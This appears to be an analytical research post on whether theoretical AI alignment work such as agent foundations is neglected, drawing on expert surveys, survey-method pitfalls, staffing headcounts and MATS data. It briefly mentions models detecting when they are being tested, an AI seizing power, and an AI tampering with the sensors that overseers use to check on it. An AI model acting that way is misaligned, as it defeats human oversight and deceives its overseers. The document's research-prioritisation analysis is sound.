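The proposals are also hard to use as evidence of neglect. One expert might suggest a project because nobody is doing it, another because an existing team should be ten times as large, and a third just because they consider the current work very important.

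### Polls of the wider field

Researchers outside alignment have less reason to favour a particular alignment agenda, and there are many more of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The survey was the third in a series by the research group AI Impacts. Respondents broadly agreed that research on minimising the risks of AI should have higher priority.

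The survey is some evidence that safety research as a whole gets too little priority, but it doesn't help in choosing between approaches, because it didn't rank them. Many respondents may not have been thinking of alignment. More than half thought that six scenarios, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality, warranted "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Someone worried about fake videos would want more research on detecting them. That person and a decision theorist could both support giving safety more priority, while each thinking that the other's work already had enough money.

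Wording also affects the results of surveys with thousands of respondents. Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when machines would be able to replace human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but didn't reach 50% until 2116 for every occupation becoming fully automatable. The two events are very similar, and Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap.

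The effect may be smaller for questions about priorities, which don't require anyone to predict a date. But if the survey had asked about individual approaches, wording would probably have mattered a lot. Many machine learning researchers have presumably never read a paper on embedded agency, so their ratings would have depended heavily on the one-line description in the questionnaire.

Other polls of experts cover risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveys AI experts on their disagreement over existential risk. The largest recent example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts. In a Delphi study, participants typically answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome,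 such as more than a million deaths, between 2025 and 2030. The risks they considered most important included weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, the centralisation of power, and false information.

The study's findings don't by themselves justify a ranking of research with weapons evaluations near the top and agent foundations far below. A severe risk might already have plenty of researchers, or might need other measures more than research. The study recommends regulation, liability and mandatory insurance. It is also unclear which risk agent foundations should be credited with reducing. A theory of how goals work could help prevent an AI system from seizing power on its own, but it would do little to stop a person from using an obedient system to build a weapon.

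### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus, unlike these polls, is about research. The first edition came out of a conference in April 2025. For the 2026 edition, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in July, the writers updated it with proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other recent attempts to set priorities. They sent the draft to a 14-member steering committee and to everyone attending a second conference in May, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, including staff of AI companies, universities and governments. The writers aimed to bring together points of broad agreement, and the process they describe did not include asking participants to rate or rank topics.

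The 2025 edition covered three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. The 2026 edition added a fourth, society's resilience to failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Its priorities also responded to the previous year's events, including cyberattacks and sexual abuse images made with AI, the rapid improvement of openly released models, and models that can detect when someone is testing them.

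Theory and formal verification have a modest place in the 2026 edition. The chapter on development follows a sequence from safety engineering, in which developers specify what a system should do, build it, and then verify that it meets the specification. The building step includes programs and "world models" that come with formal guarantees. The verification step includes formal verification, interpretability, and tests of how systems cope with unfamiliar conditions. The part on specification discusses assistance games, mathematical models in which an AI system helps a person while uncertain about that person's goals. According to the chapter, nobody has solved the problem of defining a person's true goals when their preferences are incomplete or easily changed. Stuart Russell, one of the researchers who developed assistance games, sits on the steering committee.

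Hardly any of this appears in the overview for policymakers. Its priorities fall into seven areas, such as cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control, and formal verification and theory don't appear under any of them. The only priority that refers to the part on verification is red-teaming for groups of AI agents.

One likely reason is that incidents drive so much of the update. When a chatbot encourages a vulnerable user's delusions, there is a victim and a news story, and research on flattery by chatbots gets higher priority. A bad definition of agency causes no reportable incident, at least until someone builds a dangerous system on it. The writers note a similar problem in their chapter on risk assessment. Acting early on an emerging risk can waste effort, but waiting for clear evidence can lead to "systematic neglect of certain risks". They recommend analysing risks that haven't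 yet materialised with methods that nuclear safety engineers already use. They don't apply the same reasoning to the choice between empirical and theoretical research.

The strongest argument for conceptual work comes in a note on terminology. A common definition of alignment covers an AI system's goals, values and behaviour. According to the note, however, scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice alignment research deals only with behaviour. That gap could support a case for funding agent foundations research, but the note mentions it only to explain how people use the word "alignment".

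The writers set out to identify areas that need more investment, and in one case they are blunt, calling research on AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized". But such judgements are difficult to make in a negotiated text. Saying that one approach gets too little investment raises the question of which gets too much, and with over 100 contributors, the answer is likely to be somebody's own work. Adding another topic to the list is much easier because nobody loses by it.

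The conference also looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that rival companies and countries can share without losing much. Its examples are mostly practical, such as agreed risk thresholds and shared filters that keep weapons instructions out of training data. Theory should also qualify, since most papers on agent foundations would give nobody a commercial advantage. The choice of participants may partly explain the practical focus. Neither MIRI nor ARC appears among the contributors' affiliations, so few participants may have had a reason to ask for more work on agent foundations.

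## How much do the sample, the wording and the category list decide the answer?

The sample, the wording and the category list decide most of the exact ranks, but probably not the general order. In the IAPS survey, changing one vote would have taken first place from the top area. But no reasonable recalculation of the published ratings puts decision theory or embedded agency near evaluations. A bigger doubt is that the people who never answered might have rated the areas differently, which reanalysing the existing answers can't rule out.

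### The people who didn't answer

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to take their survey, and 53 answered. Suppose 80% of those 53 held some view, such as that evaluations deserve more money than theory. The share among everyone invited would be about 8% (0.80 × 53/515) if the other 462 all disagreed, and about 98% if they all agreed.

The gap between the two limits always equals the percentage of people who didn't answer, so here it is 90 percentage points. Sending more invitations doesn't narrow the gap if only a tenth of the new people reply. A response rate of 15%, which Grace and colleagues achieved in their survey of AI authors, would still leave a gap of 85 points.

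Hardly anyone believes either extreme. Assuming that non-respondents aren't too different from respondents narrows the range. If the share among non-respondents is within 20 points of the respondents' 80%, the overall share is between 62% and 98%. But a sceptic would question that assumption.

Picking 60 non-respondents at random, asking them persistently and paying them well to answer would be more informative than sending another 500 emails. Say 48 of them answer, and half of those 48 hold the view. Then between 40% and 60% of the sampled people hold it, depending on the views of the 12 who still refuse. The range for everyone invited shrinks to 44–62%, plus about ten points either way for sampling error.

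Non-response shifts an average rating by the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by how much their average rating would have differed from that of respondents. If non-respondents would have rated the importance of embedded agency half a point higher, the average among everyone invited would be about 4.0 instead of 3.55. But if they would also have rated everything else half a point higher, the ranking would stay the same. Non-response changes the ranking only if non-respondents would have rated theory differently relative to other work.

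O'Brien and colleagues say they spread their invitations roughly evenly across the categories, yet at least a dozen people rated theory, while none of the six fairness areas got more than two ratings on both questions. This is slight evidence that theorists of some kind were more willing to answer than many other specialists, though the survey can't show how many agent foundations researchers ignored it.

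### Three votes for first place

Three people rated the importance of forecasting new AI capabilities. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.83, putting it third. A 3 would have put it sixth. For embedded agency, which 11 people rated, one extra point from one person would raise the score by only 0.28, but that would still move it from 59th to 57th because the scores in that part of the table are so close.

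A common remedy is to pull each area's average towards the overall average, most strongly where there are few ratings. One way is to add five imaginary respondents to each area who give the survey's average ratings, about 3.8 for importance and 3.5 for tractability. Tools for monitoring AI agents, with nine real raters, then come first, and forecasting drops to third or fourth. The adjustment doesn't help theory, because low-scoring areas with three or four ratings move up towards the average faster than embedded agency, which has 11.

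Even a dozen ratings leave a lot of uncertainty when raters disagree. Verifiable architectures averaged 3.92 for importance across 12 raters. If those raters were a random sample of specialists, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.9 to 4.95, which corresponds to importance ranks from about 70th to third.

Since the tractability question put slow research at a disadvantage, one might hope that theory would do much better on importance alone. It mostly doesn't:

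| Area | Rank by promise | Rank by importance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable and robust architectures | 45 | 41 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 51 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 43 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 58 |
| Causal incentives | 71 | 69 |
| Control theory | 72 | 65 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | joint 19 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 44 | joint 3 |
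| Supply chain security | 41 | joint 7 |

All six areas in the theory category rise but stay in the lower half of the 76. The areas that rise most are in security, where respondents considered the problems very important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Formal verification gains 11 places, whereas decision theory and embedded agency gain three combined. The budget and deadline therefore explain very little of the low ranks of agent foundations.

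The rule for dropping areas with too few ratings could remove the best candidates from a search for neglected approaches, because an approach that hardly anyone works on will tend to have few raters. Besides fairness and ethics, the rule removed whole-brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) and tests of whether AI systems can automate AI research. The rule is sensible for a ranking, since an average of two ratings is very unreliable. But listing the dropped areas separately, with the number of raters, would at least keep them in view.

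### Two communities that seldom meet

AE Studio recruited on forums, while IAPS wrote to people who had published papers. These methods reach different people, and that alone can change the result. Suppose that 60% of forum readers find theory promising but only 20% of paper authors do. A sample with four forum readers for every author would show 52% support for theory. With the same opinions in each group but the proportions reversed, support would be 28%.

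Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the related divide between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and used keywords to classify each as safety, ethics or mixed. Safety keywords included "corrigibility" and "power-seeking", while their definition of ethics research covers topics such as fairness and accountability. They measured collaboration by co-authorship rather than citations, because a citation is a poor sign of real collaboration. They report that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two papers stayed within one community.

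That figure probably makes the divide look deeper than it is. The share is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both, so it presumably depends on how Roytburg and Miller treated the authors with a mixed record, who make up 51% of the network. Another of their measures shows a smaller gap. In five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of the pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher can be connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels are shuffled at random.

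Still, people share survey links through the same kind of connections that lead them to write papers together. If the first people to share a survey all work on safety, ethics researchers will be slow to hear of it. Direct invitations avoid this problem, but IAPS's experience with fairness shows that people may not answer a survey that seems meant for someone else. The conference data also leave out preprints and forum posts, so an agent foundations researcher who publishes only on the Alignment Forum is missing from both of Roytburg and Miller's communities.

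The word "alignment" is also ambiguous. Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to research around 2016 on preventing advanced AI systems from acting against human interests. Academics and companies later adopted it, often to mean that a model does what its users want. Someone who trains chatbots to follow instructions can truthfully call themselves an alignment researcher and have no use for a theory of embedded agents. Jha and colleagues propose separate pools of reviewers for research with different aims. Surveys could similarly recruit from several lists, ask respondents what they mean by alignment, and report each group's answers separately.

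### Insiders and people who left

Most researchers probably overrate their own area a little, but the effect on the results depends on which areas each person rates. Suppose 100 respondents think every area deserves a 3, but each adds a point for their own. Sixty work on interpretability and five on theory. If everyone rates every area, interpretability averages 3.60 and theory 3.05, only because more respondents work on interpretability. If people rate only their own area, both average 4.

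AE Studio's ranking is vulnerable to the first problem, which IAPS mostly avoided by having people choose their fields. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a future survey record each person's expertise and use it in the analysis, which would make it possible to compare insiders' and outsiders' views of each area. If decision theorists rated decision theory 4.5 and everyone else rated it 2, that difference would be more useful to know than the average.

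Neither survey separately reports the views of people who used to do theory. Say 40 people have worked on an agenda and ten still do, nine of whom find it promising. A survey of the current team would show 90% support. If the other 30 left because they lost faith in the agenda, support among everyone who has tried the work is 9 out of 40, or less than a quarter. If 15 of them left only because their funding ran out and would gladly return, it is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Leaving out former theorists can make theory look better or worse than it should, depending on why they left.

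Some former theorists now have other jobs in alignment and may well have answered both surveys, but their answers are mixed in with everyone else's. Others have left the field altogether. In the comments on the forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, someone who had been "out of the game" for a couple of years still had firm views on what the core of the problem is. A survey of current researchers would probably miss this person. It wouldn't be hard to find such people by listing everyone who wrote an agent foundations paper or major forum post from, say, 2015 to 2022, and asking what they do now and why they stopped.

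### What goes under "theory"

AE Studio's theory category included corrigibility, and IAPS's included control theory. Academics may draw the boundary elsewhere. Roth's graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, includes social choice (how to combine many people's preferences), the calibration of predictions, debate between AI systems, and competition between AI providers.

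The IAPS ratings show how much this matters. The table averages the promise scores of the areas that fit each definition:

| What counts as theory | Areas | Average promise |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS's theory category plus the general theory of deep learning | 10 | 9.1 |
| IAPS's theory category | 6 | 10.7 |
| Decision theory and embedded agency only | 2 | 11.4 |
| The nearest matches to four topics in Roth's course | 4 | 13.6 |
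| All ranked areas | 76 | 13.7 |

The four matches are pluralistic value alignment, uncertainty quantification, debate, and mechanism design. Someone else might match them differently, and different respondents rated them. But on these figures, a funder who thinks of theory as Roth does would conclude it is about as promising as alignment research in general, while one who includes the theory of deep learning would rate it far lower. The agent foundations areas score below average in any case, so their low score isn't just the result of sharing a category with control theory.

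### Lists, blank boxes and the order of questions

Giving people a list of options can change their answers a lot. In one experiment, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. About 60% chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list, but only about 5% gave that answer when they had to use their own words.

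Blank boxes may not reveal what people really think either, because respondents tend to write whatever is already on their minds. Someone who spends all day testing language models will more easily think of a missing test than a missing theorem. A list reminds them of theory, but it also makes them very unlikely to think of approaches that aren't listed, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to find what everyone has overlooked. The IAPS survey offered a box for missing areas only after respondents had rated a whole category, when the list had already shown them what an answer should look like.

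A better procedure takes two rounds. One group first answers an open question before seeing any list, and two people independently sort the answers. A second group then rates a list of everything that came up, including ideas that only one person mentioned.

The order of the questions matters too. In 1948, American pollsters asked whether the United States should let in reporters from communist countries, and a little over a third of people said yes. When people were first asked whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters, nearly three-quarters said yes to the question about communist reporters, presumably because refusing now seemed unfair. In an alignment survey, someone who has just agreed that the field isn't on track may feel it would be inconsistent to say its agendas cover the possibilities well.

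IAPS randomised the order of its items, which is the standard precaution, but randomising works less well with three raters than with hundreds. If an area benefits from appearing in the first half of the list, it has a one-in-eight chance of appearing there for all three raters.

Survey designers could measure how much asking about "promising" rather than "neglected" approaches changes the answers. They would ask a random half of the respondents how promising each approach is and the other half whether it needs more researchers. No one seems to have tried this with alignment researchers.

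### Ratings from before the AI proofs

AE Studio and IAPS had both finished collecting answers by March 2025, so their respondents rated theory when people still had to find nearly all the proofs. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) describes language models as "toys" for serious mathematics in 2024 and "interesting toys" in summer 2025. The entry for early 2026 is "holy god". By September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners had signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, stating that language models could solve major open problems in many fields.

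Theory has almost certainly become more tractable since then, but how much more depends on how theorists spend their time. dynomight estimates a personal productivity gain of only about 50%, even though AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. Mathematicians also have to think of theorems, organise the results and understand them, and AI speeds up some of these steps much less than others.

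If AI reduces a share p of the work to almost nothing and leaves the rest unchanged, output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − p). A 50% gain corresponds to p = 1/3. If proofs take up 80% of the time in formal verification but only 20% in embedded agency, AI could make the first up to five times as productive, but the second at most 1.25 times. These shares are guesses, but the difference between the two areas is probably real.

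The effect on the IAPS ranking could be large. If respondents now rated the tractability of formal verification at 4 instead of 3.09, it would rise from 54th to 27th. If they raised embedded agency's tractability from 3.09 to 3.5, it would rise from 59th to 50th. Both estimates assume that no other area has become easier, which favours theoretical areas, because AI has also made evaluations much quicker to write and run.

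Alignment researchers disagree about how much easily produced proofs will help. Optimists argue that such proofs help safety more than capabilities, because trial and error is enough to make a model more capable but may not be enough to make it safe. They add that a theorist with a new definition can now quickly check whether it has absurd consequences. Sceptics reply that there are hardly any precisely stated problems whose solution would make advanced AI much safer. They think the hard part is turning a worry about AI into a mathematical question, and an AI system that proves whatever it is given doesn't do that.

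Many of the optimists accept that good concepts are scarce, so they and the sceptics disagree largely about how much fast checking helps people find them. If the sceptics are right, the proofs of 2026 strengthen the case for conceptual research, because when one step in a process takes almost no effort, an extra person is usually most useful at the step that is still slow.

AI's success has also changed who might do the work. Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Jacob Tsimerman announced right after receiving a Fields Medal in summer 2026 that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He did so because he feared human extinction and saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. He is now scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying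 AI risks (Hemmadi, 2026). If other mathematicians follow, it will be harder to argue, as some IAPS respondents may have done, that funders of theory would run out of good people to hire.

It is unclear whether newcomers can help. Tsimerman himself thinks that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better theory, especially in the short term, but that the stakes justify trying everything. The former insider who commented on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* doubts that it is feasible to point people to the parts of the problem that matter. If that is right, a hundred new mathematicians might mostly work on the parts that are easy to explain. An updated survey should therefore ask separately about finding definitions and proving theorems.

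### A question that measures neglect

The following question would measure neglect more directly than any of the ratings so far:

> Think of 100 researchers typical of everyone now working on technical AI alignment.
>
> 1. How many of them do you think work mainly on each approach below?
> 2. Reassign them as you see fit. The total stays at 100, and anyone you move will be as good at the new work as at the old. How many should work on each approach over the next five years?
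> 3. Take the approach to which you added the most people. Why aren't they working on it already?

The list would include evaluations, interpretability, post-training, formal verification, agent foundations and other conceptual work. Each category would have a short description and two example papers, and respondents could add categories that aren't listed. The categories would appear in random order.

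Because the total is fixed, respondents can't ask for more of everything, as they could in the 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, where this caused some confusion. The assumption about skill separates the value of the work from doubts about hiring. Respondents can raise those doubts in part 3, where they could attribute neglect to a lack of money, a lack of able people, difficulty publishing, other researchers' belief that the approach won't work, or hardly anyone having thought of it. Their answers would help to show whether they think an approach is neglected for good reasons or bad ones.

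Part 1 is useful because researchers can be badly wrong about who works on what. By the low estimates in the 2025 Shallow Review, roughly 1,260 people work on theory, evaluations, interpretability and post-training, and 14 of them, or about one in 100, work on theory. A respondent might believe that 15 in 100 work on theory and think ten would be enough. Asked only whether theory should get more or fewer people, they would answer "fewer", even though they want about ten times as many theorists as there are.

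## Do researchers work on what they call neglected?

No published survey records both what each alignment researcher calls neglected and what that person works on, so nobody can answer the question directly. Indirect evidence suggests that more people want to do theoretical or conceptual work than existing organisations will employ. If so, theory stays small mainly because there are few jobs in it, and less because researchers recommend it to others while working on something else themselves.

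### What a direct test would need

The simplest test would be to ask researchers which approaches are neglected and how many hours a week they spend on each. AE Studio's 2024 survey came closest. Respondents could write down what they thought was neglected, and the company released the anonymised data. But the only background questions mentioned in the write-up are about respondents' role in the field and their employer, not their research area. An employer's name sometimes indicates the research area, since someone at the Causal Incentives Working Group probably does theory, but someone at OpenAI could be doing almost anything. Respondents to the IAPS survey chose their areas of expertise but weren't asked what was neglected.

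Another test would be to track the whole field over time. If a third of researchers had called an approach neglected in 2024, one could check whether its staffing then grew faster than that of other approaches. No survey has published the share of researchers who call theory neglected, and the staffing estimates in the Shallow Reviews are too rough to show modest growth.

Comparing what one group calls neglected with what another group works on can mislead. Suppose 10% of one sample call theory neglected and 10% of another sample work on theory. The people who call it neglected might be theorists who want more colleagues, or interpretability researchers who want someone else to do it.

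### Why people can call an approach neglected and stay where they are

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, five of whom work on theory, and all 100 think that ten should. Everyone would call theory neglected, but only five more people would need to move into it. The other 90 could keep testing models without contradicting that view.

If *a* of *N* researchers work on an approach and everyone thinks *b* should, the share of the others who need to move is (*b* − *a*) / (*N* − *a*). With 5 of 100 researchers working on theory and everyone thinking 10 should, that is 5/95, or about 5%. If everyone thought 60 should, it would be 55/95, or about 58%. Most researchers outside theory would then be in the wrong job by their own judgment, and it would be fair to ask them why.

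Even when only five people need to move, somebody has to work out which five. Each of the 95 may reasonably think a colleague is better suited, and nobody will move if they all think so.

People also differ in what they are good at, so two researchers who agree on the value of theory may have good reason to do different work. Suppose both think one theoretical result is worth two experimental ones. A researcher who could produce either ten experimental results or four theoretical ones in the same time should stick to experiments, because four theoretical results are worth only eight experimental ones. A colleague who could produce either six experimental results or five theoretical ones should switch to theory, because five theoretical results are worth ten experimental ones.

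A small number of theorists doesn't show that researchers are insincere when they call theory neglected. It is more useful to find out how many people want to do theory and what stops them.

### Where people work and what they apply for

A headcount from September 2025 estimates that organisations doing technical AI safety research employ about 620 FTE. Its compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, estimated their staff after visiting their websites, and put each organisation in one category. Agent foundations has 8 FTE at three organisations: five at Dovetail, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. With ARC's four, listed under "theoretical AI safety research", and one person working on provably safe AI, the total is 13, or 2% of the field. MIRI's technical research team would have added about ten before MIRI closed it in 2024.

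The true number of theorists is probably higher, because the headcount assigns each organisation to one category and so misses theorists at organisations in other categories. It counts all 50 technical staff of the UK's AI Security Institute under evaluations, although the 2025 Shallow Review credits the institute with much of the work on asymptotic guarantees. It also counts Timaeus and Simplex, which both apply mathematical theories to neural networks, under interpretability. Reclassifying both organisations and five to ten of the institute's staff as theory would give about 30 theorists, or 5%.

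Other errors affect the total. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI commented that it had about 18 technical researchers, not the 10 listed, and that the method misses academics who work on safety without calling it that. Some of those academics will be theorists, so it isn't clear whether leaving them out raises or lowers theory's share.

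From its respondents' written answers, AE Studio picked out brain-like AGI as one of the approaches they called neglected. The headcount lists one person under that heading, Steve Byrnes, so the respondents were right that few people work on it.

The big AI companies publish little theory. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The papers came from company websites and arXiv, and each was put in the one category that fitted best. Papers on better ways of using human feedback made up 39% of the total, and papers on mechanistic interpretability made up 24%. There was no category for theory. The closest was "safety by design", which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways, and it had two papers. A theoretical paper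 on debate would have counted as work on human feedback, and forum posts weren't included.

These shares are approximate. When Stein-Perlman (2024, *IAPS*) shared the results on LessWrong, Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at DeepMind, replied that the data missed about half of DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability work. Theory's share is probably lower than it looks, unless the search missed theoretical papers at the same rate. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) later used some of the same data to study 9,439 company and university papers, but it focused on governance and doesn't give a newer figure for theory.

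The numbers are higher among people who apply to mentor in training programmes. For the winter 2024–25 MATS programme, 87 people applied to mentor newcomers. About 17% of them were in a track called "AI agency", which covers agent foundations, cooperative AI, value learning and shard theory. Twelve advisers, only one of whom worked on agent foundations, rated the applicants, mostly in areas they knew. MATS generally accepted people with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some who scored between 5 and 7, to keep the research varied and to offset possible biases among the advisers.

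This didn't put the agency track at an unusual disadvantage. MATS accepted 40% of the track's applicants, compared with 61% in oversight and control, 57% in evaluations and 29% in interpretability.

| Group | Total | Nearest category to theory | Number in it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants to mentor at MATS, winter 2024–25 | 86 with a track | AI agency | 15 | 17% |
| Mentors accepted | 38 | AI agency | 6 | 16% |
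| Scholars accepted | 77 | AI agency | 10 | 13% |
| Papers from three AI companies, 2022–24 | 80 | Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Staff of technical safety organisations, 2025 | 620 FTE | Agent foundations, theoretical research, provably safe AI | 13 | 2% |

Part of the difference comes from the breadth of the agency track, but adding value learning and multi-agent alignment raises the headcount's figure from 13 to only 27 FTE, or 4%. The kind of people MATS attracts may also explain part of it, since MATS then stood for "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars".

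Still, with two cohorts of ten such scholars a year, MATS alone would train 27 people in about 16 months, as many as all those organisations employ. Many of those scholars will have to work on something else, whatever they think is neglected.

The scholar numbers depend on how many places MATS gives each mentor, so they don't show what newcomers would choose freely. Among 1,331 people who applied to MATS's programmes in 2024, interpretability was the most popular interest. MATS considered it too dominant in the field, and its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 programme lists a shift away from it among the planned changes. The plan for the following summer cut interpretability from 44% of scholars' research to 35%, mainly in favour of oversight and control, another mostly empirical area, which rose from 17% to 27%.

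### Employers and would-be theorists

yams, Jones and colleagues asked employers and funders what kinds of people they needed, in 31 interviews for MATS in early 2024. They describe three types of researcher. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Connectors come up with new ideas that link theory to experiments, and Amplifiers are good at managing people and projects. Connectors are not quite the same as theorists, since most of them can also run experiments. But few organisations wanted even them.

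The AI companies had long lists of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators to work through them. Small organisations had usually formed around one Connector's vision and had little need for a second Connector. Funders of independent researchers had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Academics were somewhat keener on Connectors. yams and colleagues believed there were few opportunities for theoretical work that isn't grounded in current AI technology.

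Many aspiring Connectors were apparently applying to MATS and similar programmes. This is the best available evidence that a shortage of jobs is a bottleneck, because the people interviewed decide whom to hire and fund. If researchers simply preferred experiments, employers would struggle to find Connectors.

Interviews with existing organisations are weaker evidence that conceptual work is under-resourced. One interviewee complained of "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas", and an employer who rejects a theorist for having bad ideas isn't neglecting theory. The interviews also miss the places where a new agenda might start. One commenter said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants.

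When MATS did another 23 interviews at the end of 2025, employers still preferred Iterators. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work of running experiments. That expectation may not lead to any jobs. A reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report had held up, and was told that MATS hadn't formally done so.

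It takes a great deal of time and discussion to become a good Connector, according to yams and colleagues, so if the employers are right, waiting until 2027 to train Connectors would be a mistake. Organisations have little reason to fund this training in advance, because they would pay for several unproductive years and the researcher could then take a job elsewhere.

Hiring practices add to the problem. According to MATS's later interviews, employers have so few senior people to supervise newcomers that they mostly hire people who need little supervision. They rely on recommendations from trusted researchers who have worked with the candidate. Dozens of people can give an evaluations researcher such a recommendation, but very few can do so in agent foundations, and some of those few have no job to offer and little contact with those who do.

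MIRI's retreat from theory shows how much can depend on one employer. A commenter on MATS's retrospective would have liked five named researchers to continue their empirical work on agent foundations at MIRI, which had turned to technical governance instead. In a comment on another post, a former beneficiary of MIRI's support argued that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. In this commenter's view, MIRI had made real progress but had engaged too little with earlier research, so its failure was weaker evidence against agent foundations than people assumed.

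AI companies are unlikely to fill the gap. Delaney and colleagues considered three reasons for a company to do safety research: improving its reputation, complying with regulations, and making its products more useful. Training with human feedback helps with all three to some extent. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to gain much more incentive to work on safety by design, and concluded that this research might progress slowly without outside support.

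### Skill, feedback and prestige

Some people who think theory is neglected would be bad at it. In Abram Demski's agent foundations stream, part of the theory track of the autumn 2026 MATS programme, a candidate's fit is described as roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. If one researcher in ten were strong in each, and the two skills were unrelated, only one in 100 would be strong in both, or about six out of 620. The skills probably go together somewhat, and people can learn them, but the shortage of people with both could alone explain why most researchers leave theory to others.

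Skill can't be the whole explanation, since a shortage of able people should make employers compete for them. They might compete for the best theorists if they could recognise them. According to yams and colleagues, employers can tell which of two Iterators is better by comparing their papers, code and results on timed programming tests. But several experts may have to talk to a promising Connector for weeks to recognise one.

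Slow feedback therefore makes it hard for theorists to prove their ability to employers, which is a poor reason for a field to have few of them. A better reason is that it also makes it hard for them to find out whether they are wrong. A MATS fellowship lasts ten weeks, and theory fellows have to produce something by the end, even though the programme says that theoretical results typically take longer than empirical ones. It expects many of them to keep refining their results afterwards.

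Prestige is a less convincing explanation. AE Studio suspects that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability partly because progress there is prestigious. But yams and colleagues found that people in AI safety seem to regard a complete model of how AGI could go wrong as "high-status". The large number of aspiring Connectors also suggests that people find big ideas attractive. Machine learning conferences and AI companies may well have different standards, and job seekers have to care about those.

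### Wentworth's argument that the field drifts towards easy problems

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, gives a bleaker explanation. He compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth, whose own work is largely theoretical, thinks these researchers work on tractable problems that have little to do with humanity's survival. He takes this as given, referring doubters to earlier writing, and focuses on how the field got there.

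The main cause is selection for visible results. Suppose two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice studies eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, realises that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him, even though it is hard to measure whether his work matters.

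Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, half of those on hard problems leave, but only a tenth of those on easy ones do. After three years, about six people are left on hard problems and 36 on easy ones, even if all 100 believed throughout that the hard problems were neglected. Wentworth's selection model explains how a field's work can drift from its members' opinions without anyone being a hypocrite.

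Wentworth describes a similar selection at AI companies, where a chief executive who wants to build AGI first will hear from several safety researchers and adopt whichever one's views are easiest to reconcile with racing ahead.

The second cause is psychological. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that a capable AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, but sees nowhere to start. She goes back to something easier and afterwards finds a reason why it will help. Wentworth thinks people with about the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc are less likely to do this, because they know more mathematical tools to try. He recommends recruiting such people instead of typical science students from effective altruist clubs, and giving them a community mostly separate from the existing field.

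The MATS and headcount figures fit the selection model. The broad category that includes agent foundations makes up 17% of would-be mentors and 13% of scholars, but 4% of staff. A shortage of jobs would produce the same pattern, however, and the figures compare different people at one time rather than following one group over several years. MATS could tell the two explanations apart by asking its former agency scholars what they do now and why. Wentworth is right about them if most say that they got stuck, but if most say that nobody would pay them, the field has lost people who were still making progress.

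Wentworth acknowledges that selection would also operate if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. So the model can't show that theory is neglected. A later reviewer of the post argued that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensible prioritisation of tractable problems. The reviewer also thought that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars, and that many agent foundations approaches were growing along with the rest of the field.

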